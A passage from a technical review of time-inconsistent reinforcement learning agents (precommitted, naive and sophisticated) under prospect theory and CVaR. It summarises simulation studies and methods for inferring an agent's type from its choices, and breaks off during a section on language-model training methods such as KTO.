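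*Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* addresses continuous-time tasks whose dynamics the learner does not know. Its algorithm alternates between two stages. The first stage holds fixed a set of auxiliary functions, which describe the outcomes the agent expects as judged from each evaluation point. Fixing them turns the problem into an ordinary, time-consistent one with a modified reward, and the algorithm improves the policy on that problem. The second stage holds the policy fixed and refits the auxiliary functions to the outcomes the policy produces. When neither stage changes anything, the policy is an equilibrium, provided the functions involved are smooth enough.

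A learner of this kind can behave naively for a time. If its first forecast in the running example predicts that the agent will gamble at B, it will enter at A while already switching to the 100 at B. It will prefer the sure 20 to entering only after it refits the forecast.

The paper proves that the refitting stage converges and tests the whole algorithm on two financial tasks, neither of which involves prospect theory. In the first, an investor again trades average wealth against variance. After 10,000 episodes, the learned policy was close to the known solution, and the method was faster, more accurate and more stable than a comparison method with randomised policies. But the developers had given the policy the exact form of the solution, so the program only had to find the coefficients. The second task was to track a target portfolio under inconsistent discounting, with more flexible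 networks. The learned policy again came close to the theoretical one, but it varied noticeably more between runs than a policy trained under ordinary discounting, so an equilibrium seems to be harder to learn than an optimum, even when the method works.

### Consistent but worse

Moving from naive to sophisticated behaviour need not be an improvement. *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?* (Zhang, 2023) gives an example in which an agent controls a system without any randomness and wants to keep a cost low. The only equilibrium is to do nothing, at a cost of zero. Another plan has a negative cost as judged from every moment before the end, so the agent would prefer it at each of those moments.

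The agent does not find this plan by revising one choice at a time. If all later selves do nothing, acting for a short while can only add to the cost. The better plan works only if the selves at many moments change together. Zhang compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, where two players both lose because neither can trust the other, and argues that a single agent has no reason to treat its own future selves as opponents.

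The naive strategy can fail in the same way. In another of Zhang's examples, the agent's target for its action at any later moment is twice the time until then, and it tries to minimise the total amount by which it misses this target. The target for the present moment is always zero, so the naive agent never acts. A plan that starts high and declines steadily to zero would make the total miss a sixth smaller, judged from every moment before the end.

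In a task with separate steps, the last self always makes its best choice in equilibrium, so no other plan can be better for every self, though one can be better for all the earlier selves. In the three-decision example, the plan "enter, toss, gamble for the 400" is worth 36.6 from A, against 20 for the equilibrium, and 116 from B, against 100. The agent rejects this plan only at C, where it prefers the sure 180. Backward training gives this last preference priority, so the agent ends up taking 20 at A. Zhang's examples do not involve prospect theory, but the comparison needs only the scores already calculated.

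Whole-episode training from A can find the ambitious plan because its updates change all three choices to improve one score. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* defends the equilibrium by arguing that an agent that learns while acting for a person should keep its plan open to re-evaluation. That is a good reason if the person will judge the plan afresh at C, but continued learning from later states does harm if the person cares about the result as judged from A.

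### When the naive pattern lasts

Continued learning produces the naive pattern when updates change a later choice to suit a later evaluation point, but the earlier choice still reflects the old later choice. The pattern lasts if the earlier choice gets no further updates, as when a developer fine-tunes only on the final stages of a task.

The error can also last when the choice at A does get updates, if the data are out of date. Suppose the developer retrains that choice on episodes recorded when the agent still gambled at B. In those recordings, the agent has a 5% chance of 180, which is worth 23.7, so it keeps entering although it now always takes the 100. Refreshing the data removes the error, unless the program pools the returns and gets stuck at an entry rate of 68%.

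The pattern is temporary if the task has a last decision, training updates each choice using the agent's current behaviour at later ones, and the later choices keep their own evaluation points. Training then ends in an equilibrium. If the developer instead goes back to scoring whole episodes from A and adjusts all the weights, the pattern also disappears, but the agent returns to the precommitted plan.

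Training may end while the agent is still in a temporary stage. When each round of learning relies on the behaviour from the previous round, the first decision in a task may be the last to settle. A task with 50 decisions could need 49 rounds, and if a developer stops after ten, the agent's last few choices may be consistent while its early ones still rest on outdated forecasts. Updating from the last decision backwards avoids this, but the agent must then practise in late states before early ones, and ordinary episodes visit them in the opposite order.

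## Simulations that set the agent types side by side

Problems worked by hand show that the three types can differ. Simulations can show whether they also differ in larger environments, and whether agents learn the behaviour that the calculations predict. Few experiments compare agents that differ only in how they treat risk over time, and most of those use CVaR instead of the CPT value.

### Three planners above a lava pit

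In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) placed three agents on a small grid. Each starts in the top left corner and can move left or right. Leaving on the right is the goal and gives a reward of 3. Leaving on the left means quitting and gives a reward of −2. Any move may also push the agent one row down, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. An agent that drops off the bottom lands in a lava pit and gets a reward of −15.

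All three agents use CVaR over the worst 18% of outcomes. The precommitted agent applies it once, from the start. The second, which Gagne and Dayan call "fixed", applies it afresh in every state to the returns still possible. The third uses nested valuation, which applies CVaR again at every step to the already distorted score.

The precommitted agent heads for the goal from every cell, even in the bottom row, where a slip lands it in the lava. The fixed agent also sets out for the goal, but turns back towards the left exit if it slips to a lower row. The nested agent quits at once. At much higher or lower risk levels, the three behave more alike and either pursue the goal from every cell or quit from the start.

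A simplified version with different numbers shows why the first two agents behave differently. Suppose the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips onto a ledge. From there it can turn back for a sure loss of 2 or press on, ending in the lava with probability p and at the goal otherwise. Evaluated from the ledge, pressing on is better only if p is below 5%, because falls into the lava weigh heavily in the average of the worst 18% of outcomes. Evaluated from the start, the worst 18% of episodes include every episode in which the agent slips. The precommitted agent therefore averages over everything that can happen on the ledge, and presses on as long as p is below about 28%.

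Gagne and Dayan computed the policies by dynamic programming with known slip probabilities, so none of these agents learned by trial and error. For the precommitted agent, they adjusted the risk level after each move and interpolated between 21 levels. The resulting routes contain no training noise, but the simulations don't show whether a learner would find them.

The fixed agent plans like a sophisticated one, though it is easy to mistake for a naive one because Gagne and Dayan call it time-inconsistent and describe it as dropping its original plan on a small decision tree. Dynamic programming settles later choices first, so on the grid the agent's first move already allows for turning back after a slip. The comparison has no naive agent. Such an agent would start towards the goal, as the precommitted plan requires. In the bottom row it would head left, because Gagne and Dayan report that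 a precommitted agent starting there at the same risk level does so. The naive and sophisticated agents would therefore make the same choices at the start and in the bottom row.

### Early luck and later caution

Gagne and Dayan's *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) adds a second navigation task. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach a goal on the right, with a lava pit along the bottom row between them. Its moves sometimes go astray, so the short route close to the pit is dangerous. Gagne and Dayan again computed the routes by working backwards.

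At the same risk level, the nested agent climbs straight to the top, crosses there and comes down at the end. The precommitted agent passes closer to the pit at first and stays further from it towards the end. The fixed agent is less cautious than the nested one and does not become more careful late in the journey.

A simpler task in the same paper shows why the precommitted agent grows more cautious. The agent has to survive several steps to collect a reward, and each step ends the episode with probability 5%. Suppose three steps remain and the score is CVaR over the worst 30% of episodes. Those 30% include the 5% that end at the first step. If the agent survives that step, the other 25 percentage points are a share of the 95% of episodes still running, so its risk level falls to 26%. After the next step it falls to 22%. Each step the agent survives lowers the level, which gives the remaining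 danger more weight. Gagne and Dayan call this the inverse of the "house money" effect, in which gamblers take more risks with money they have just won.

The nested agent's risk level does not change with luck, but its caution can build up over the steps. In another of their tasks, each of four stages gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. At a 10% level, nested valuation assigns −1 to each stage and −4 to the whole task, the worst case. CVaR applied once to the total return gives about 0.88.

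Nesting can, however, be less cautious than applying CVaR to whole episodes. In the survival task at a 10% level, nesting halves the value of the reward at every step, so a reward of 1 three steps away is worth 0.125. When CVaR is applied to whole episodes, the value is 0, because about 14% of episodes end before the reward and the worst tenth therefore contains only failures.

### The same ledge under prospect theory

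In both grids the precommitted agent is either bolder after bad luck or more careful after good luck. Barberis's precommitted gambler, by contrast, keeps playing while he wins and stops once he is behind. The different scores can account for this difference, as the ledge example shows when p is 15%. The CPT values below use all of Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, with a reference point of zero.

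| Score | Judged from | Press on | Turn back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 18% | the start | 1.5 | 0.2 | press on |
| CVaR at 18% | the ledge | −12 | −2 | turn back |
| CPT value | the start | 1.08 | 1.17 | turn back |
| CPT value | the ledge | −3.57 | −4.14 | press on |

With CVaR, the precommitted agent presses on and an agent that re-evaluates along the way turns back. With the CPT value, the choices are reversed. From the start, a fall has a 1.5% probability, which the weighting curve for losses more than triples. On the ledge, the probability is 15%, and the curve raises it by less than half. The sure loss of 2 also looks worse from the ledge, where pressing on offers a chance of avoiding any loss.

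The reversal occurs only with particular numbers. With the CPT value, the two evaluation points disagree only if p is between about 14% and 17%, whereas with CVaR they disagree between 5% and 28%. Still, the reversal means we can't infer a CPT agent's type by analogy with the CVaR grids, because persisting in danger marks the naive or sophisticated agent here but the precommitted agent in those grids.

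### Learning from whole trajectories or step by step

Zhou and colleagues compared learners rather than planners, mainly their own Trajectory Q-Learning and the step-wise quantile network of Dabney and colleagues. For the problem with two gambles in a row, they used a table in place of a neural network. The step-wise learner settled on taking the sure loss both times, and the trajectory learner settled on gambling both times. Both results match the hand calculation.

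In the second test, the agent walks from the upper left to the lower right corner of a small map. Every step gives a reward of −2. A yellow cell gives 100 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing, a blue cell always gives 20, and an orange cell gives −100. Each coloured cell gives its reward only once.

Repeated gambles make this map hard for the step-wise learner. On a simplified map, suppose the agent chooses three times between a yellow and a blue cell, and the score is CVaR, the average return over the worst tenth of episodes. A single yellow cell scores 0 and a single blue one 20, so the step-wise learner picks blue at the last choice and, working backward, at each earlier one. But three yellow cells score about 84, more than the 60 for three blue ones.

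Zhou and colleagues report that the step-wise learner converged to the blue cells, while the trajectory learner found a route with a significantly higher CVaR. They also tested Lim and Malik's threshold method, which did slightly better than the step-wise learner but missed the best route, a failure they attribute to errors in the method's CVaR estimates.

The step-wise learner's routes during training fit the equilibrium interpretation of its updates. After 20,000 steps, the last two of its six moves matched its final route, and after 100,000 steps the last four did. It settled its choices from the end of the episode backwards, as a sophisticated agent does.

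Zhou and colleagues write that the step-wise learner's returns were always negative, which is puzzling. A six-move route has a total penalty of 12 and a single blue cell gives a reward of 20, so a route through blue cells should end with a gain unless it also crosses an orange one.

The third test changes Mountain-Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. It adds a random penalty scaled by a factor c. Driving with almost no force brings a penalty of 2c a quarter of the time, and driving with full force brings a penalty of c at every step. Gentle driving therefore has a lower average penalty per step, but it takes longer to reach the top. For c of 0.5 or more, the trajectory learner did significantly better than the step-wise one, which hardly managed to finish the task. For c of 0.25 or less, the difference was smaller and both learned good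 policies.

This result is harder to interpret because the two learners differ in more than their evaluation point. The trajectory learner also sees its history and trains an additional value network. One of the four scores Zhou and colleagues used was the plain average, under which judging afresh causes no conflict, so any advantage would have to come from the memory or the extra network. Because they describe the pattern for all the scores together, it is unclear how much time inconsistency contributes.

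### One network for many risk levels

Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a network that receives the stock (the adjustable running total) as an input. They drew the starting stock at random during training and found this essential for a single network to handle many goals.

The first test used an environment without randomness. On a 4 by 4 grid, one corner gives a reward of 2 per visit and another gives −1, and the agent has to end with a return as close as possible to a requested number. The results cover 30 training runs, with 200 episodes per requested number for each trained agent. The agents averaged 6.95 when the requested return was 7 and −7.87 when it was −8. Discounting makes some of the requested returns impossible to reach exactly.

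The CVaR experiment used a grid with a safe exit that gives a reward of 1 and a distant exit that gives 3. Each cell next to the distant exit gives a reward of −2 with probability one half. At low risk levels the agent took the safe exit, and as the level rose it went to the distant one more often. On the shortest routes, the safe exit is only slightly better than an unlucky trip to the distant one, with discounted returns of 0.994 and about 0.988.

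In some episodes the agent ended with nothing, which is worse than either exit at any risk level. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to the choice of the starting stock, which depends on the network's estimates. If the estimated shortfall is zero for every action, the agent chooses at random. Discounting also makes a negative stock grow in size at every step, until no return can make up for it. The agent then fails to carry out its precommitted plan because of an estimation error at the start, although its preferences never changed.

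The same network can also maximise the average over the best fraction of returns. In this test the agent could only move down or right, and moving down three times gave it three 50% chances of winning 1.5. With the fraction set to 1%, it won all three about one time in eight, as it should. But after a first miss it could no longer reach its threshold, so all its actions had the same score and it moved at random. About 3% of episodes ended with nothing, as random moves would produce. With the fraction near 100%, where the agent should maximise the average return, it got 2.6 of a possible 2.99.

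These tests vary the risk level but keep the agent precommitted. They show that a network can learn to carry a threshold through an episode, but not how much better it performs than a step-wise learner.

### Learners trained on the CPT value

Lepel and Barakat's simulations use the full CPT value, but they compare objectives rather than agent types, and all the agents train on complete episodes. In the task that offers a sure 2 or a 50% chance of 5, Lepel and Barakat also trained an agent with an exponential, risk-averse utility. Unlike the CPT agent, it took the sure option for both gains and losses.

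In one of their largest tasks, a household with solar panels and a battery decides hour by hour how much electricity to buy or sell at real market prices. An agent whose weighting function gives extra weight to bad outcomes kept its battery charged until the end of the day. An agent whose function gives extra weight to good outcomes sold heavily when prices were high, at the risk of having to buy power back at night. Over 10,000 test runs per policy, the first agent's bad days were the least bad, the second agent's good days were the best, and an agent trained to maximise the average return had the highest mean.

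In a driving task on a city grid, the learner sometimes got stuck on the route with the best average return, because that route was also a local optimum for the distorted score. Lepel and Barakat added a bonus for random actions and reduced it during training, and on the larger grid they first trained the agent on the average return. Such an agent's behaviour therefore depends on its training schedule as well as its objective.

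They also trained agents to trade Bitcoin on data from May 2018 to March 2022. At each step, an agent could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out. Lowering the reference point or the exponent in the utility function gave higher CPT values. Neither result is much evidence of a change in behaviour, because the same trades count as larger gains from a lower reference point, and a gain below 1 becomes larger when raised to a smaller power. One would have to compare the trades themselves to show that behaviour changed.

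Limited memory constrains all these agents. Lepel and Barakat write that in their simple experiments they gave the networks at most one previous state besides the current one, although their appendix mentions several past states for the electricity task. The Bitcoin agent observes market data and its last position but not its total profit so far, so it has the same limitation as the policy that could not observe its total in the two-step betting task.

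Two other projects are similar to this one. *Deep CPT-RL* (2021) trained a simulated robot to move through a crowd, comparing training on the CPT value of complete episodes with training on the average and on CVaR. With suitable settings, the CPT agent had fewer bad outcomes than the agent trained on the average, and its best outcomes were only slightly worse. Lepel and Barakat also cite a 2023 paper by Foo, Lesmana and Pun about a trading agent. Its title pairs a "CPT actor" with quantile estimates of returns. If the actor scores only the returns still to come, the agent would resemble the distributional learner rather than the precommitted one.

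### The missing comparison

A targeted search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no study that trains precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents on the full CPT value in the same environment. The search did not cover journals or conference proceedings separately, so such a study may exist.

*Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024) derives all three strategies mathematically rather than by simulating learning, and its investor gives extra weight to the present but does not distort probabilities. The naive investor plans to take one level of risk in the current period and another from the next period on, but solves the problem again each period and postpones the switch, so always takes the first level of risk.

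*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) uses Tversky and Kahneman's parameters to simulate people playing games against AI agents. One kind of simulated player knows the game's payoffs from the start. The other learns average rewards and applies the CPT formula only when it chooses an action. The two differ in what they know about the game, not in how they treat their own later choices. The second kind resembles the network that behaved naively in the problem with two gambles, since its learned values don't reflect the distorted choices it will make later. One version also moves the reference point 5% of the way towards the latest payoff at every step, which could make plans inconsistent even without probability weighting.

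According to Lepel and Barakat, a 2021 method by Ramasubramanian and colleagues applies the CPT formula to each period's cost and adds up the results. Dynamic programming can optimise this sum, so the agent has no conflict between evaluation points, but its objective differs from that of a whole-episode agent. Comparing the two would therefore mix a difference in agent type with a difference in preferences.

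The naive agent is left out most often. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* calls the naive agent's policy "dynamically optimal", but sets it aside because such policies generally lack a clear interpretation and theoretical guarantees. These are reasonable grounds for not recommending a policy, but predicting what a replanning program will do still requires the naive agent as a baseline.

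An experiment with all three types would also need a carefully chosen environment, because the agents in the lava grid and on the ledge behave differently from one another only within limited ranges of risk. On a standard benchmark with arbitrary rewards, three correctly built agents could easily behave the same.

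## Behavioural data and the inference of an agent's type

The researchers who ran those simulations knew each agent's type because they had built the agents. An observer who has only a record of choices must infer both the agent's preferences and its type, and an error in one leads to an error in the other.

In the running example, the precommitted agent enters and gambles, the naive agent enters and takes the 100, and the sophisticated agent takes the 20. But an agent that maximises ordinary expected utility could make any of these choices too, given the right utility for each prize.

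| Observed choices | Utilities of 0, 20, 100 and 180 that would explain them |
|---|---|
| enters, gambles | 0, 4, 100, 324 |
| enters, takes the 100 | 0, 1, 11, 21 |
| takes the 20 | 0, 20, 100, 180 |

With any of these utilities the agent never changes its ranking of plans, so the three types behave the same way. Hey and Lotito (2007) therefore note in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* that an experiment can distinguish the types only in people who violate expected utility theory.

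Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models*, note that a plan an agent drops does not show up in its choices. They therefore look at choices from several sets of options and work out which combinations would rule out a naive or a sophisticated agent.

In the running example, one extra choice can distinguish the naive agent from any expected-utility agent that takes the 100 at B. If the observer offers a one-off choice between a 5% chance of 180 and a 10% chance of 100, the expected-utility agent must pick the 10% chance of 100. The naive agent picks the 5% chance of 180, which it values at 23.7, against 18.6 for the other gamble.

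Hey and Lotito also asked their 50 student subjects to bid for the right to play each problem. The bids help identify sophisticated agents, who would value the running example at 20, whereas naive and precommitted agents would value it at 23.7. Most of the students appeared naive or precommitted, and very few sophisticated. But people are inconsistent, and according to Hey and Lotito, roughly 25–35% answer the same question differently on a second occasion.

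### Risk aversion that looks like habit

An observer has to get an agent's attitude to risk right before inferring its type. Gagne and Dayan showed what can happen otherwise, using existing data from 792 people who had completed the "two-step task". On each of 200 trials, a participant chose between two images. Each image led to one of two further states, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, where the participant chose between two coloured squares and either got a reward or did not. The chance of reward drifted separately for each square, so people could not be sure of the current chance for a square they had not tried recently.

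Gagne and Dayan's model estimates a reward rate for every square and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. A learning rate sets how far each outcome moves the estimate. The model then scores each option by its CVaR, at a risk level fitted to each participant, and is more likely to choose options with higher scores. At a risk level of 100%, the CVaR is the average and the model ignores risk. A separate parameter captures perseveration, the tendency to repeat the previous first choice whatever its score.

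The risk-sensitive model had a lower average Bayesian information criterion (BIC) than the risk-neutral one, 368.8 against 371.5. BIC measures misfit and adds a penalty for each parameter, so lower is better. The risk-sensitive model had the lower BIC for only 40.2% of participants, but for many of them the improvement was large. Many also had a fitted risk level below 20%, which means strong risk aversion.

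When Gagne and Dayan fitted the risk-neutral model to these risk-averse people, they seemed to learn more slowly and to persevere more. In a simulation that shows why, an agent gets used to option A, which then stops giving rewards. The risk-neutral agent switches to option B on trial 10. Agents with increasing risk aversion switch on trials 11, 12 and 13, because they know less about B, which makes its worst cases look worse. An observer who leaves out risk has to explain the delay by slow learning or perseveration. Gagne and Dayan confirmed this by simulating risk-averse agents without any perseveration and fitting the risk-neutral model to their choices. The fitted learning rates were too low, and the fit wrongly attributed perseveration to the agents.

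Some perseveration remained in the human data even after accounting for risk. The estimates for individuals are also rough, since the risk levels recovered from simulated choices had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the true ones.

The task cannot distinguish the types. Gagne and Dayan's model applies CVaR afresh at each stage, but they report equivalent results for the precommitted and nested forms. They consider the task too simple to reveal the differences between them, and designed their lava grid partly as a basis for future experiments that could do so.

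### Inferring preferences and type together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, treat the type as one more unknown. Their agents are inconsistent because of discounting. A reward that is d steps away counts only 1/(1 + kd) as much as an immediate one, where k is a constant. The probability of choosing action a in state s, as the agent sees it from d steps earlier, is

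$$C(a;s,d)\propto e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]},\qquad \mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]=\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

U is the utility of the action, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. A larger α makes the agent pick the best option more reliably. The two types differ only in how they forecast a′. A naive agent uses C(a′; s′, d + 1), as if its later self would discount from today's standpoint. A sophisticated agent uses C(a′; s′, 0), the rule it will follow when it reaches s′.

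The inference starts with a list of candidate agents, each a combination of utilities, beliefs about the world, a type, a value of k and a value of α. For each candidate, the program calculates the probability of the observed choices and multiplies it by the candidate's prior probability. It then divides each product by the sum of the products over all candidates, so that the results add up to 1.

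The same steps work for prospect theory. Suppose an observer of the running example knows the prizes and the weighting curve, considers the three types equally likely, and sees the agent enter and take the 100. Suppose also that every agent deviates from its best choice about 18% of the time. Repeated answers would then differ in 30% of cases, the middle of Hey and Lotito's range. The naive agent makes the observed choices with probability 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.67. Each of the other two types makes them with probability 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15, because one of the choices must be a slip. The observer should therefore put the probability that the agent is naive at roughly 70%, rising to roughly 90% after a second identical episode.

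In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, an agent sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. If the agent is naive, it must prefer the café, since it set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts when it reached the shop. In another example, the agent goes to the doughnut shop in two episodes and to the café in a third, by a detour that avoids the temptation. Their program gave a probability of 59% that the agent prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that it prefers doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

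Just 54% of the 50 people who saw the same three episodes thought the agent preferred the café, and human judgement was the only standard of comparison, since nobody knew the agent's true preferences. In another experiment, people saw only one episode, with no background information. They most often explained the agent's behaviour by false beliefs or simple preferences, and less often by time inconsistency. The program ranked the explanations similarly, because time inconsistency explains the path only if the utilities lie in a narrow range. Similarly, the types in the running example can be told apart only for a narrow range of sure amounts at A.

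### What a wrong type does to the inferred preferences

Suppose the sure prize at B is an object, and the observer wants to find out how much the agent values it. The rest of the running example stays the same. The agent enters and takes the object.

| Type the observer assumes | Inferred value of the object |
|---|---|
| Naive | at least 76 |
| Sophisticated | at least 107 |
| Precommitted | at least 127 |

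A naive agent enters whatever the object is worth to it, because it intends to gamble, so its choice of the object at B shows only that it values the object more than a gamble worth 75.7. A sophisticated agent enters only if it values a 10% chance of the object more than the sure 20, so the object must be worth at least 107 to it. A precommitted agent must also have preferred "enter, then take the object" to "enter, then gamble", so the object must be worth at least 127 to it.

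If the agent is naive and values the object at 100, an observer who assumes it is precommitted or sophisticated will overestimate that value and can then mispredict later choices. For example, the agent would choose a sure 115 over the object, but an observer who assumes it is precommitted would predict that it chooses the object.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study precommitted (which they call "resolute"), naive and sophisticated agents that choose better options more often, as in Evans and colleagues' model. Even with unlimited data, an observer who knows the agent's type generally cannot infer its rewards well enough to predict what an agent with a different discount function would do.

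Suppose an agent in a two-step task counts a reward one step away at half its value. If the observer adds 10 to every reward in the second state and subtracts 5 from the reward for going there, the agent's behaviour stays the same, because the options in the second state all improve equally and the changes cancel at the first choice. The observer therefore cannot tell the original rewards from the altered ones using behavioural data. But for an agent that counts a reward one step away at 90%, the altered rewards make the second state more attractive by 4, so it may choose differently. Skalse and Abate prove a version of this for nearly all tasks of limited length. Their theorems do not cover CPT agents, and they suggest prospect theory as a topic for future work.

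### Prospect-theory behaviour from other objectives

An observer may also be wrong to assume that the agent has a prospect-theory objective. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies an agent that maximises only the average discounted reward. Its state is a number, which we can think of as its wealth, and the episode ends in catastrophe if its wealth falls to zero. At each step the agent takes either a safe action, which changes its wealth by a fixed amount, or a risky one.

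In one version, the safe action adds 1 to the agent's wealth, and the risky one adds 24 with probability 65% and subtracts 30 otherwise. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, but at a wealth of 30 or below a single loss would end the episode. That would bring a penalty of 100 and forfeit future gains, which are worth about 102 for an endless series of risky actions at the discount factor of 0.95. The agent therefore takes the safe action when its wealth is 30 or below and the risky one when it is higher.

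In another version, wealth shrinks on average whatever the agent does. The safe action subtracts 16, and the risky one adds 30 with probability 40% and subtracts 50 otherwise, an average loss of 18. In the 16 states closest to zero, the safe action causes immediate ruin, so the agent gambles.

An observer would see the agent avoid risk when it is gaining and seek risk when it is losing, as prospect theory describes. Losses also seem to affect it more than gains. Far from the boundary in the growing version, a losing gamble reduces the value of the agent's position about 2.23 times as much as a winning one increases it. With equal stakes, the ratio would still be 2.14. Tversky and Kahneman's factor for losses was 2.25, but Chen warns against treating that factor and the agent's ratio as estimates of the same quantity. The general pattern held across 495 parameter settings, and an agent that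 learned by trial and error reproduced it.

Chen's agent has no probability weighting and satisfies the Bellman equation, so it never abandons a plan. If an observer fits a CPT model to its choices and assumes the agent is naive, the model may predict reversals that never occur. Moving the catastrophe further away while keeping the stakes the same would help distinguish Chen's agent from a CPT agent. Chen's agent would become bolder, whereas a CPT agent with a fixed reference point would respond only to changes in the probability of each return.

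The choice of model also matters when a program learns what people want. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated a robot moving among pedestrians. They ran 50 simulations of each of the robot's seven possible actions to estimate the distribution of outcomes. Artificial users then compared pairs of actions, some by expected utility and others by CPT. Two learning programs used these comparisons to infer how much the users cared about features such as progress and collisions. One program assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the CPT parameters as well.

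Each program did better when its assumption about the users was correct. With CPT users, the expected-utility program's errors stayed high as the number of comparisons grew, while the CPT program's errors fell steadily. With expected-utility users, the CPT program did worse, presumably because it had more parameters to estimate. The results are preliminary because the experiments used five random seeds and no human subjects.

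The weighting function in that experiment shows how the wrong model distorts the inferred rewards. With its standard parameters, a 1% chance of a collision gets a weight of 5.7%, and loss aversion multiplies this by 2.25. If we ignore the curvature of utility, the user reacts as if a collision were about 13 times as bad as it is to them. For a 50% chance, the factor is only about 2. An expected-utility program has to treat a collision as equally bad in both cases. If it learns mainly from scenes where collisions are unlikely, it will overestimate how much the user wants to avoid more likely ones.

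All these comparisons concern single actions, so the users' types make no difference. Identifying a type requires at least two decisions in a row.

### A test in three parts

In the running example, an observer can distinguish the types by watching the agent at B under two conditions and asking for its plan at A. The sophisticated agent never reaches B when the sure amount is 20, so the observer first lowers the amount to 15. Every type then enters, because entering is worth at least 18.6 to each of them. An agent that maximises the average return still takes the sure amount, since entering brings at most 10 on average.

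| Agent | At B after arriving from A | At B when the episode starts there | Plan at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted, recognises where the episode started | gambles | takes the 100 | enter, then gamble |
| Precommitted, observes only the current state | gambles | gambles | enter, then gamble |
| Naive | takes the 100 | takes the 100 | enter, then gamble |
| Sophisticated | takes the 100 | takes the 100 | enter, then take the 100 |
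| Maximises the average return | does not arrive | takes the 100 | take the 15 |

The choice at B after arriving from A identifies the precommitted agent. The plan separates the naive agent from the sophisticated one, because only the naive agent's plan differs from what it later does. Starting the episode at B shows whether the agent gambles because of the risk it took to get there. A precommitted agent that starts at B makes its plan there and takes the 100, just as the precommitted agent on Gagne and Dayan's grid would turn back if it started in the bottom row. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) compared people who faced a choice at once with people who had first survived a risk, and found no evidence of a difference.

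How an observer can learn an agent's plan depends on the program. A replanner computes a complete plan at A, and the observer can log it. A distributional learner stores the returns it expects from entering, so the observer can check whether these include a 5% chance of 180 or a 10% chance of 100. With a frozen policy trained on whole episodes, the observer has only the action probabilities. People can state a plan, but having to plan ahead may change how they see the problem. Hey and Paradiso, in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, found that people valued strategically equivalent problems differently depending on the timing.

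The observer can also offer a commitment instead of asking. *Anticipating preference reversals* (Le Yaouanq, 2015) compares people's commitments with their later choices to test whether they foresee their own reversals. Suppose the agent at A can enter with a commitment to gamble at B, but the prize is then 175 instead of 180. This option is worth 23.0 from A. The sophisticated agent accepts it because it would otherwise take the 100, which makes ordinary entry worth only 18.6. The naive agent expects to gamble anyway and sees no reason to give up 5 of the prize, so it enters without the commitment and then takes the 100.

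### Where the test fails

A policy that observes only the current state cannot distinguish arriving at B from starting there, so it gambles in both cases if its training always began at A. An expected-utility agent whose utility is the square of the prize behaves the same way in all three parts of the test. An observer who can retrain the agents can tell them apart by starting every episode at B, because the CPT learner will switch to taking the 100 and the expected-utility agent will keep gambling.

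Adding a step counter to the policy's input would let it tell the two situations apart, but it learns to act differently in them only if some training episodes started at B. Similarly, if the sure amount is lowered to 15 and the policy never encountered that amount in training, its choice at A may be weak evidence of its type.

Randomisation makes an agent's type harder to infer. A precommitted policy that gambles on about 80% of its visits to B sometimes takes the 100 and looks naive, but it would do so three times in a row in fewer than 1% of cases. Only one entry in ten leads to B, so three visits take about 30 episodes. An observer who controls the simulator can save time by fixing the random draw so that every entry leads to B. This does not affect a frozen policy, but an agent that is still learning would come to treat B as common and stop gambling there.

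Repeated visits to the same state are not always enough to identify an agent's type. A policy that gambles half the time could be a precommitted one whose training stopped early or a naive one whose choices are very noisy.

The pattern in the table also applies only to this example. On the ledge, continuing after a slip can indicate a different type under CVaR than under the CPT value, so an observer must know the score at least roughly to infer the agent's type from the test.

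## Language-model agents and what overseers can expect from each type

As far as public documents show, no developer has trained a deployed language-model agent on the CPT value of complete episodes. Companies do not publish all their training objectives, so such an agent may exist. Research on prospect theory and AI agents often applies the theory to the people. Tung and colleagues use it to model users who give feedback, and *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* assumes its AI players maximise the average payoff.

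Some training methods for language models borrow parts of prospect theory. Whether these methods can make an agent abandon its plans depends mostly on whether they distort probabilities.

### Kahneman-Tversky optimisation

The best-known borrowing is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). It fine-tunes a language model on single responses that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. The value of a response is

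$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if it is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the new model and under the old one. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the new model's own responses. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly it flattens. Training maximises the average of v over the data.

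The formula has a reference point and a curved utility, but Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out probability weighting because people do not see the full distribution of a model's outputs. Loss aversion is optional, and λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. The recommended settings give desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones.

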